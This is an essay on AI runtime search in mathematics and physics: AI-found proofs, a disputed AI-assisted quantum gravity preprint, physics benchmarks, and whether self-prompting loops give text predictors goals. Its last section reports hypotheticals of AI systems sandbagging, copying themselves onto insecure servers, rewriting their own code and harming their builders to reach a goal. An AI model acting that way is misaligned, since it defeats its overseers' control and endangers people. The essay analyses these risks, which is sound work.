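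They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas, and put those ideas into new prompts. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens, or 130 million pages at a thousand tokens a page. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two rival mathematicians alleged it was about $15 million.

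Unlike FunSearch, this search had no program to score every candidate. It apparently used Lean only at the end, when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning the finished proof into code. Until then, the agents, Codex and the researchers had to judge which half-finished ideas were promising. A search in physics would require the same judgment, but without a final check in Lean to catch mistakes.

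The proof solves the prize problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. But many experts think of the problem as one without an outside force, and Scientific American reports that nobody knows whether the method can work without one.

The training data is also disputed. The two rivals, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, to work on closely related equations. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, some of the search had already happened in their conversations with OpenAI's models. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, according to Understanding AI.

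### The zeros of the zeta function

The other prize problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

for complex numbers s with a real part above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to all other numbers except 1. The places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros lie at the negative even numbers and are of little interest. The hypothesis states that all the others have a real part of exactly ½.

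Even a weaker statement would be very useful. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is wrong by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes, and the estimate is off by at most about 10¹² if θ = ½ or 10²¹ if θ = 7/8. Before 2026, nobody could prove that all zeros have real parts at most θ for any θ below 1.

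In August, Anthropic described a search related to this problem. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were copies of itself with separate tasks. They ran 2,400 commands, tested ideas numerically against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. His messages were mostly encouragement.

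Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis. It combined methods from several papers, including one from 2000. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total, about 1/4,000 of the number used on Navier–Stokes.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) describes three and a half hours of runtime search by one of the subagents. Claude had assigned it an idea for limiting the zeros off the line. The subagent found that this idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way Claude had not suggested.

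On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that most of the results came from a fixed procedure that used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI published summaries of some of the reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

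The release also contained errors. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one of them, and it revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. People have to check the rest by reading, which may be slow. A mathematician told Information Age that one of the papers was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

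The most important manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement above, with θ = 7/8. OpenAI departed from its fixed procedure for this result, so the three-hour average doesn't apply to it. People also edited the text to make it readable. Number theorists have since worked through the argument, including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), though number theorists had expected such a proof to need new concepts.

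The proof combines ideas that were already in the literature, as Swanson did when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks known physics and mathematics already contain the parts of a theory of quantum gravity. But the system that found the proof could try combinations of ideas and discard them.

### The Riemann hypothesis itself

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. He had worked on it from 6 October to 16 November, using an internal version of Claude. Nobody seems to have published how much compute the work took.

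Alpöge steered the work more than Anthropic's staff member had in August. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he had not mastered some of the mathematics it used.

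He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. One of these two checked the proof, which had taken six weeks to find, in only about three minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report.

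Alpöge's note had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this had been a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports, and conceded that the code compiled but was "full of garbage". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the code, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has checked the shortest version with several programs and found no errors.

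Mathematicians still lack an explanation of the proof that they can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page account, written with the help of three AI systems, is incomplete. In early December, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that no human fully understood the proof and that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person reached the same result at almost the same time, which would suggest that the result could be proved with existing mathematics.

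It is too early to say whether Claude's proof contains a new concept. Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof relied on connections of this kind, but nobody can tell which of the two the full proof relies on until somebody can explain it.

### Has anyone taken the search away?

A trained network that can reason at length, make many attempts and submit the result to an exact checker can go beyond what mathematicians had achieved. To find out how much the network could do without these aids, researchers would have to give it the same problems and make it write the proof immediately. No such test seems to have been published, and the available comparisons vary something other than whether the network can search before answering.

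Epoch AI tested different networks with the same budget of $300 per problem. Four models solved nothing, while Astra solved two problems and solved them again on every further attempt. A runtime search of this size is therefore not enough unless the network is good at proposing and judging steps.

*OEIS Open*, a test with 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, compared agents with and without subagents and a library of papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither addition improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. Most of the success on those conjectures therefore came from a single model reasoning and using its tools. The basic agent could still try something, see it fail and try again, so the test allowed search at runtime.

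The October release suggests that better training may be able to replace some runtime search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's new model. Astra had failed on most of these at about $550 an attempt, while the new model's results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. This would fit the trade-off Jones measured in Hex. But dollars and hours of thinking are hard to compare, the average covers only the results OpenAI chose to publish, and the new model didn't have to find its proofs in Lean.

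All of these networks were also trained with reinforcement learning, which the original question excludes. Even if one of them could write a new proof without any reasoning, that ability might come from searches during that training.

A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Problem 74 is a good choice because its solution is elementary and Astra solved it in all six attempts. The models Epoch AI has tested learned from text written before anyone solved the problem. Researchers could have Astra write 10,000 proofs with no reasoning beforehand, check each one, and then repeat the test with the version of the network from before reinforcement learning. One correct proof from the earlier version would show that a text predictor can, at least occasionally, solve an open problem by writing the proof directly.

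The length of the answers does not rule this out. The unit distance proof would take roughly 18,000 tokens, and Sernau and colleagues cut the code for the Riemann hypothesis to less than half a percent of its original length, so the record of a search can be far longer than the argument it finds. But a model writing directly would have to choose the right approach in its first few lines, before it could find out whether that approach works. Qwen3-32B solved none of the problems in a competition for school students when He and colleagues removed its reasoning. Astra is a much stronger model, but problem 74 is also much harder, and all 10,000 attempts in the test will most likely fail.

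## Can text and calculation alone settle quantum gravity?

Proof is enough to settle a mathematical question, but, as Science 2.0 points out, a theory of gravity can be free of contradictions and still not describe our universe. So even a machine that had read every physics paper and never made an algebra mistake might be unable to determine which theory is true. Physicists currently lack both a theory that fully makes sense and an observation that would show which theory is right.

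### Where the standard method fails

Physicists calculate the outcome of a particle collision as a sum of finer and finer corrections. In electromagnetism, each further level of correction brings in another factor of about 1/137, which measures the strength of the force. Gravity's strength depends on the energy E of the particles. Each further level brings in a factor of about (E/E_P)², where E_P is the Planck energy,

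E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV.

Here G is Newton's constant, c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and one GeV is roughly the energy contained in a proton's mass.

The most powerful collider, the LHC near Geneva, reaches 13,600 GeV, about 10¹⁵ times less than the Planck energy. At the LHC's energy, the factor multiplying each successive correction is around 10⁻³⁰, so the corrections hardly matter. But each correction also includes a sum over particles that appear and vanish during the collision, and these can have any energy. Above the Planck energy, the factor is greater than 1, so each level of correction is larger than the one before and produces new kinds of infinities.

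*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), the disputed preprint of 25 November, gives the usual example of two gravitons scattering off each other in empty space. At the second level, the calculation needs an extra term containing the cube of spacetime curvature, and nothing in Einstein's theory fixes the term's size. Xataka dates this dead end to 1985.

At low energies the standard method works, but the effects it predicts are far too small to measure. Quantum effects should change the gravitational attraction between two objects by a fraction of about (ℓ/r)², where r is the distance between them and ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At a distance of one millimetre, that is about 3 parts in 10⁶⁴. Even measuring this effect would not distinguish most candidate theories, because any theory that has gravitons and agrees with general relativity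 should predict nearly the same value. The candidates differ near the Planck energy, and a collider using the LHC's magnets would need a ring about 2,500 light years around to reach it.

Chandrasekaran also describes what the main approaches leave open. String theory replaces point particles, which would meet at a single point, with tiny strings that split and join. The theory reproduces general relativity at long distances, but the calculations are again a series of corrections, and the series doesn't define the complete theory. Loop quantum gravity starts from the geometry of space at one moment. Researchers still have to show that its results don't depend on how one slices spacetime into moments, and that Einstein's equations reappear at large scales. A third approach, AdS/CFT, defines quantum gravity completely using an ordinary quantum theory on the boundary of spacetime, but our universe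 doesn't seem to have the required kind of boundary.

Jonathan Oppenheim, the preprint's best-known critic, questions whether gravity is a quantum force. In his theory, spacetime stays classical and fluctuates at random. Physicists have proposed laboratory experiments that could test his theory by checking whether gravity can entangle two small masses, but the experiments are extremely difficult. A positive result would count against Oppenheim's theory but would not decide between string theory and loop quantum gravity.

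### A consistent theory and a confirmed one

A candidate theory has to pass several checks that need no new experiment. It must reproduce general relativity at large scales and ordinary quantum mechanics where gravity is weak. Its probabilities must add up to 1. Its predictions must not depend on which coordinates physicists use to label events, a property of general relativity called diffeomorphism invariance. Most physicists also expect it to explain the entropy of black holes,

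S = A/(4Għ),

where A is the area of the black hole's horizon, in units that set c and Boltzmann's constant to 1. The entropy measures how many internal arrangements look the same from outside. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, S is about 10⁷⁷, so the number of arrangements is e to that power.

Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking obtained this formula by calculation in the 1970s, and nobody has confirmed it by observation. A black hole of that mass should have a temperature less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, and the much warmer microwave radiation that fills space hides its glow. A theory that gives the right entropy therefore agrees with another calculation, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a measurement.

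A system that had only text and calculation could in principle find a theory that passes all these checks. Confirming it usually takes new observations, although existing measurements can provide some of the evidence, as they did for Einstein. Under the equations he published in 1913, Mercury's orbit would turn only 18 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law predicts, but the measured excess was 43. He later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning them. His 1915 equations gave 43 without any adjustment. That measurement had been in print for decades, so he could test the new theory against it without waiting for new observations.

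In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight passing the sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc, about the same as a Newtonian estimate. His final theory roughly doubled this, and astronomers confirmed the larger value during the eclipse of 1919. Einstein had corrected his mistake by reasoning alone, but nobody could have learned from the literature of 1915 that the larger value was correct. Science 2.0 stresses that predicting a new result counts differently as evidence from explaining an old one.

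Quantum gravity might have a number like Mercury's 43 arcseconds per century, one that physicists have measured precisely but can't explain. An example is the ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's, which is about 206.768. A wrong theory would have roughly a one in a million chance of matching six digits by luck, so a match would supply about 20 bits of evidence. A theory that produced several such numbers would convince many physicists before anyone built a new experiment. But none of the leading candidates does this, and the right theory of quantum gravity may not determine these numbers at all. A machine that tried millions of formulas would find some that match six digits by accident, so a match counts only if the formula wasn't chosen to fit.

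### How much can a strong reasoner draw from little data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "That Alien Message" (2008) that people greatly underestimate how much a good enough reasoner could learn from a few observations. In the essay, a civilisation of very clever people works out the physics of another universe from a slow series of images sent from it. He also claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

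In 2023 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined this example and concluded that nobody could deduce general relativity from such pictures. A rough calculation supports this. An apple that falls for one second drops about 4.9 metres. Gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the ground, which adds about a thousandth of a millimetre to the fall. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by only a few millionths of a millimetre. One pixel of a webcam image would cover a millimetre or more, and air resistance would change the fall by centimetres. Three frames therefore give little more than one rough value for the apple's acceleration.

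The two claims are compatible, because Yudkowsky said only that the machine would consider the theory. Suppose a reasoner assigns a starting probability of 2⁻ⁿ to a theory that takes n bits to write down. If general relativity takes 100 bits more than Newton's theory, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. The reasoner still considers it, but the images of the apple can't raise its probability relative to Newton's, because both theories predict the same pixels.

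The literature contains much more evidence than three pictures do. It records Mercury's orbit and Einstein's main clue, the finding that different materials fall at the same rate to better than one part in ten million. Titotal's objection therefore doesn't show that a machine reading the physics of 1911 would have failed to find general relativity. For quantum gravity, though, the evidence is thin, because general relativity and quantum mechanics already predict nearly every measurement on record. Nobody knows whether the exceptions, such as the unexplained acceleration of the universe's expansion, have anything to do with quantum gravity. A strong enough reasoner might well have the right theory among its candidates and still be unable to tell which one is right.

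### A theory made with 400 million tokens

Chandrasekaran's preprint is the most ambitious attempt so far to use a language model on quantum gravity. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that Chandrasekaran is on OpenAI's reasoning team.

The theory describes a causal diamond, the region containing everything that one event can influence and that can also influence a second, later event. Light spreading out from the earlier event and light converging on the later one form the region's boundary. The two light cones meet in a closed surface, which Chandrasekaran calls the corner.

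Chandrasekaran chose light cones because they make general relativity's constraints, the equations that any starting state must satisfy, easier to solve. These equations are hard to solve on an ordinary slice of space, but on a light cone they can be solved along each ray separately. The remaining data, which can be chosen freely, describe the two kinds of gravitational wave and the geometry of the corner. He then quantizes the theory in the usual way, by replacing these quantities with operators.

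A theory without a fixed background also needs its own clock. Chandrasekaran's clock measures how far along a ray the corner lies. Gravitational waves increase the clock's reading for a corner of a given area, so setting a maximum reading limits the waves inside the diamond. He argues from this that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states.

The paper's main example of avoiding an infinity is a calculation in which a pair of gravitons appears and vanishes on a light cone. Let s = A/(4Għ), where A is now the area of the corner, and let k number the possible waves, with higher k meaning a shorter wavelength. The result is

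Σ e^(−2ik/s)/(2s²k²),

summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The terms shrink as 1/k², so the sum is finite. The standard method would first expand in powers of G, which means replacing e^(−2ik/s) with 1 − 2ik/s + … . The second piece then contributes −(i/s³)(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which is infinite. The infinity comes from expanding before adding up.

This example shows that an approximation can create an infinity that the exact answer doesn't have, but not that all of gravity's infinities arise this way. The process is much simpler than the scattering of two gravitons, and Chandrasekaran chose the phase factor e^(−2ik/s) when setting up the example.

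He also claims more generally that every sum over intermediate states is finite. The proof takes a few lines and works for any quantum theory whose probabilities keep adding up to 1 over time. The claim is therefore only as strong as the argument that this theory evolves this way.

The preprint also derives the black hole entropy formula, in which A is now the area of the horizon, and a small correction to it, (106/45) ln s. Ashoke Sen had obtained the same number by a different method in 2012. The agreement is reassuring, but the number was known in advance, and Chandrasekaran's calculation uses an established result about how gravitons fluctuate around a black hole. Finally, the preprint derives Einstein's equations, with their first quantum correction, as the theory's low-energy limit.

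The theory leaves out matter and offers nothing that anyone could measure today. The argument that a diamond of limited size contains any states uses an estimate that a footnote calls "a heuristic". Chandrasekaran says that several of the calculations and proofs came from the 400 million tokens of work with GPT-6 Astra, but the paper doesn't say which ones.

### What the critics say

Oppenheim published his objections the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls the preprint the work of a serious physicist and thinks its classical part is sound, but says it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity".

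His most basic objection is to the recipe. Position times momentum equals momentum times position in a classical theory but not in quantum mechanics, so one classical formula can correspond to several quantum ones. The resulting theories can disagree with each other, and nothing guarantees that any of them has general relativity as its classical limit. Solving the constraints before applying the recipe avoids some well-known difficulties, but it can be done in different ways, which Oppenheim expects to lead to different quantum theories. He adds that the preprint includes no check of whether its theory agrees with one that imposes the constraints after quantising.

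Oppenheim proposes three quick checks for any new theory of quantum gravity and argues that the preprint's theory fails them all. One is whether the theory gets a black hole's entropy by counting its internal states. Chandrasekaran derives the area formula from a weight of e^(−A/4Għ) for each state, which he gets by extending a change of velocity to imaginary values. He then infers the number of states from these weights instead of counting them. Oppenheim also says the proof that this number is finite is circular, because it assumes a finite total from the start.

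Another check is diffeomorphism invariance. Oppenheim says that the preprint imposes it as an axiom and doesn't show that any theory satisfies the axioms. But according to the preprint's introduction, an appendix shows that general relativity satisfies them in the variables the preprint uses, so the appendix's argument needs checking.

The remaining check is whether the theory reduces to general relativity in the classical limit. The preprint's argument relies on the Hamiltonian, the operator that moves a quantum state forward in time, and Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran never constructs it. The preprint defines the operator by applying a general conversion rule to a classical expression, which Oppenheim evidently doesn't accept as a construction. If he is right, this is the most damaging of the three objections, because the finite sums also depend on a well-defined evolution in time.

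Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list known obstacles to this kind of theory and judge how the preprint deals with each. Of the 21 they listed, they judged that the preprint solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim says he hasn't checked every detail of their assessment. His main objections don't depend on it, and they are specific enough for other physicists to test against the paper.

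Peter Woit of Columbia University was harsher. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, a Polish news report, says he dismissed the paper as worthless nonsense. He said he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims and none had held up. In his view, this one differed only in that a machine wrote it and a company paid for it. His reaction is a reasonable guide to the odds that the paper is right, but it doesn't identify an error.

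The same report quotes the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who was more sympathetic and pointed out that the paper contains work that would once have taken years. He thought it would have attracted less excitement and less fierce criticism if AI hadn't been involved. Chandrasekaran doesn't seem to have answered the objections publicly. The preprint remains an unproven proposal with several disputed steps, but nobody has shown that the whole approach is wrong.

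### Models can now do the calculations

The dispute over the preprint isn't mainly about whether Astra can do physics calculations. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* found that models could not solve most research-level problems. By October 2026 the situation was very different. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a project the physicist Suvrat Raju started with a colleague, tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics.

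A typical problem would take a leading expert in the area about a day. Most of the problems adapt a known calculation to a new case. For example, one starts from a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions, and the solver has to find the answer in four. This requires changing the equations, writing a program to solve them and dealing with points where they break down. The answers are numbers that nobody could easily guess, so a program can grade them.

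Each agent tried the problems once with web search and once without, and could write and run programs both times. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's attempts cost less than $3 per problem on average. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) explains why the press has reported several scores. In September, Raju reported preliminary results in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems. On the finished set, Astra at first scored nearly 90%. The researchers then showed it the official solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong, and it replied that the solutions contained mistakes. The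 experts checked and agreed, which raised its score to 49 out of 50, or 98%.

So around four of the 50 expert solutions were wrong, even though the problems had definite answers and the experts knew the subject well. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers a day and that it has comments on nearly all of them. Human experts would have to judge any new theory of quantum gravity, and these errors show that they can be wrong even on far easier questions.

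Most agents did about as well without web search, even on problems that need formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This supports the idea that a network's weights could hold many of the pieces of an unknown theory. But the agents still reasoned at length and ran programs, so the test doesn't show how well they would do if they wrote an answer directly.

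No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. This problem is closer to discovering a theory than the others are, because it requires working backwards from data to a law. But it is only one problem, and its solution depends partly on stretching the meaning of the question, so the agents' failure is weak evidence of what models can't do.

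### Choosing what to calculate

Before physicists can do a calculation with a definite answer, they need a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into something they can work out. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler problem that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current AI agents are poor at this, and that when asked to suggest new problems, the agents focus on details a physicist would find uninteresting. The researchers haven't measured either weakness and accept that others may have had different experiences.

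In the successful collaborations of 2026, people chose the problems. Andrew Strominger, a Harvard physicist, picked one about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, because experts had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to pose it clearly. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that a public OpenAI model proposed the answer and a more powerful internal version proved it after 12 hours.

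Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, likewise chose both the problem and the initial strategy for a preprint that Astra helped him write. The preprint concerns how to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. In his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit finds the result more interesting than OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers. But Craig was extending a proposal from the 1990s that others had mostly abandoned, and Woit doubts that more computing power will lead to anything interesting. He thinks the field needs deeper insight, and current models seem to him far from capable of it.

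These judgements about taste are subjective, and models may improve quickly. The judgements matter for the preprint because correct calculations can't show that their starting point is right. Chandrasekaran used a recipe called canonical quantisation, and Astra could do every calculation within it correctly without showing that it was the right recipe to use. That choice depends on what one thinks gravity is, and experts disagree about that in the literature.

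### Searching without an exact checker

Physics has good checks for some kinds of result. Strominger and his colleagues had worked out their gluon formula by hand for up to six particles, so they could compare the model's general formula with those results. NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* reports that they also checked it against a standard procedure that builds the result for many particles from results for fewer, and against a theorem about what happens when one particle's energy approaches zero. The physicists still spent a week checking the work and writing it up. Craig's tests even included Lean. But in both cases the model only had to work out or prove what followed from a theory whose equations physicists already agreed on, whereas the equations of quantum gravity are in doubt.

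Agreed checks can still rule out many candidates. Suppose one candidate in a million is right, and each check is passed by every right theory and one wrong theory in ten. After three independent checks, about 1,000 wrong theories remain for each right one, and after six, about one. In practice the checks aren't fully independent, because a theory that contains gravitons and reduces to Einstein's equations will tend to pass several of them whether or not it is right. Two different theories might also pass every check physicists can think of, and then calculation could not decide between them.

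A large search would also favor theories that exploit weaknesses in the checks. A program could use agents like Oppenheim's to score each candidate by how many of the 21 obstacles it overcomes, then ask a model to improve the best ones, as FunSearch does with programs. The score would rise as the theories improved, but also as they became more persuasive to the agents. A theory can appear to pass by assuming the property being tested or by reproducing a well-known number. A careful physicist might notice this in one paper but probably couldn't catch it across thousands.

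Journals are not an exact checker either. *We are in the era of Science Slop* (Oppenheim, 2025) discusses a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from GPT-5. Oppenheim says that physicists had known the answer to the paper's question for 35 years, and that the paper got it wrong. If he is right, the model, the author and the reviewers all missed the error.

Runtime search is therefore likely to help less with quantum gravity than with mathematics. It can still find errors in algebra, reject theories that contradict known physics and explore calculations too long for anyone to write down at the first attempt. But when the remaining theories all agree with the existing evidence, the system has to choose between them using the model's own estimate of plausibility, which comes from the same training as its proposals. Even after trying a million theories, it is then no better able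 to recognise the true one than a model that wrote it down at the first attempt.

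## Does self-prompting make a text predictor pursue goals?

A program can feed a model's output back to it as the next prompt and keep it working on a problem for months. If the program also scores the results and continues from the best ones, the whole system steers towards high scores and so has something like a goal, even when the network inside it only predicts text. The danger depends on what the system can do to reach that goal and on whether its developers intended it to have that goal.

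### Reaching the same place from different starts

In their conversation about AI goals, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed how a blender can be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending them. Suppose it instead spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into wherever its owner kept the fruit, took some apples and blended those, and did this in several different houses. Yudkowsky would say it was probably somewhat consequentialist about blended apples. It would keep reaching nearly the same result from different starting points, which is very unlikely unless something is steering toward that result.

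Alexander suggested that GPT-2 has a goal because it imitates text so consistently. Yudkowsky thought it was more like an ordinary blender. As far as he could tell, GPT-2 doesn't search possible courses of events for one that leads to a preferred result. A system that pursued accurate prediction as a goal might ask its users for simpler passages, but GPT-2 predicts whatever passage it gets.

AlphaGo, which he rated well above both GPT-2 and most human behaviour, is closer to the determined blender. Some of its moves look pointless until much later in the game. The Future of Life Institute notes that the best explanation for such a move is often just that it leads to a win. An observer can therefore predict the result without being able to predict the moves.

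Yudkowsky still considered AlphaGo only narrowly consequentialist. A more worrying Go program might lose on purpose so that people would play it more often and give it more games to win. It might copy itself onto poorly defended servers to play there, or rewrite its own code and test whether the new version won more. He specified that it would have to lose on purpose and copy itself without being explicitly trained to. He thought a program that matched AlphaGo by brute force on an impossibly fast computer would be more purely consequentialist, but still only about Go.

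He also called the process that trained GPT-2 "sort of consequentialist". That process reaches a low prediction penalty from many different random starting weights, although it can change only the weights.

Training can also produce a system that passes the blender test without searching when it acts. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the example of a cat catching mice. When the cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain may change. Those parts later respond automatically, but together they still tend to get the mouse because past successes and failures shaped them. Reinforcement learning could do the same to a transformer, so a system that doesn't search at runtime could still have goals.

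### The parts of a consequentialist search

Consequentialist search means predicting the outcomes of candidate plans, scoring those outcomes, and selecting plans by their score. What it can achieve also depends on persistence, which means continuing after a failure or an obstacle, and on the range of actions it considers. AlphaGo searches very well, but it considers only legal Go moves, and each search serves a single game.

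The table shows how much of this each of the four set-ups can contain when the network has only learned to predict text.

| Set-up | Candidates and predicted outcomes | Score and selection | Persistence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | At most a few, inside the layers | Hidden in the layers, finished by the last one | None | One token |
| Direct writing | One text, perhaps with some looking ahead | Likelihood of each next token | Only through the text so far | Whatever the text can say |
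| Written reasoning | As many as the text tries out | Judgements written in the text | Until the text ends | Whatever the text can say |
| Outer loop | As many as the program requests | A checker or the model's own ratings | As long as the program runs | Whatever the program carries out |

Chess networks show that a forward pass can contain a small search. A text predictor may run a similar search when it predicts an author who is making plans, because it has to work out what that author would do next. But the goal of that search belongs to the predicted author. If the prompt changes from a spy's letter to a cake recipe, the goal changes too, so the network has no fixed goal of its own.

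A model can write a well-planned result directly, without comparing many complete plans. Ngo gave the example of a poet who thinks only a few words ahead and still writes a highly polished poem. When a model reasons in writing, it can write out a plan, predict the outcome and reject the plan. It judges the plan by whatever standard the text states or implies at that point, so the standard can change as the text continues.

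An outer loop sets the score and adds a control that a text predictor lacks by itself, because people can let the program make ten times as many calls or run for ten times as long. In 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that people could run MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, at a greater search depth, but couldn't do this with GPT-3. He expected the most dangerous systems to have this kind of control.

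The loop also makes it harder to rely on a model's poor memory for safety. Ngo imagined an AI that is very good at experiments lasting a few days but loses track of its purpose after a week, because its training never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky answered that such limits can fail. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an older language model, was trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. An outer loop doesn't need the model to generalise in this way, since the program can save the model's notes and put them into the next prompt.

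### Proofs and actions in the world

Suppose we put the same text predictor into two loops. The first prompts it for the next line of a proof and keeps the line if the proof checker Lean accepts it. The second prompts it for the next action that would help a laboratory win a grant, sends the emails it writes, and repeats until the money arrives. Only the second loop searches over ways to influence people, even though both use the same network.

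Yudkowsky considered the proof loop relatively promising. He said that if a machine-readable proof of one very hard theorem could save the world, developers might plausibly get it by training a network on a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns and putting a deep search around it, though he was uncertain this would work. The outer program would provide the direction, perhaps without the system having to reason about itself.

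AI systems have since proved theorems at least as famous as his example, the ABC conjecture. But they used general models, as in the work on Navier–Stokes, so their success doesn't show that a system limited to proof steps could have found the same proofs.

Yudkowsky expected science to be riskier than theorem-proving for several reasons. People have to judge the answers, whereas a program can check a proof. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world, and on many views of science it must design experiments, which means planning actions according to what they would reveal. He accepted a middle case in which a system only studies data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran. He said this would be more dangerous than mathematics but maybe less dangerous than active science.

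A search for a theory of quantum gravity in the existing literature would be close to this middle case. It would need hypotheses and physicists to judge them, but no new experiments. If several theories remained, the physicists would probably ask the system to propose an observation that could distinguish between them, and it would then have to plan actions in the world.

Bad predictions also harm a search over actions in the world more than a search for proofs. In Yudkowsky's example from the video game Minecraft, a tree search uses a learned predictor in place of the real game. The search may select exactly the plans for which the predictor overestimates the chance of killing a dragon. Training removes such errors if conditions stay the same, but a changed environment can cause new ones. A proof loop avoids this problem because Lean returns the actual result of each step.

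### Is strong search dangerous by itself?

Yudkowsky argued that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever program surrounds it. He asked people to imagine a broken time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or feelings, but it may output something that kills its builders if their deaths would lead to more paperclips. For the same reason, he thought it makes little difference whether a superintelligence sends a DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

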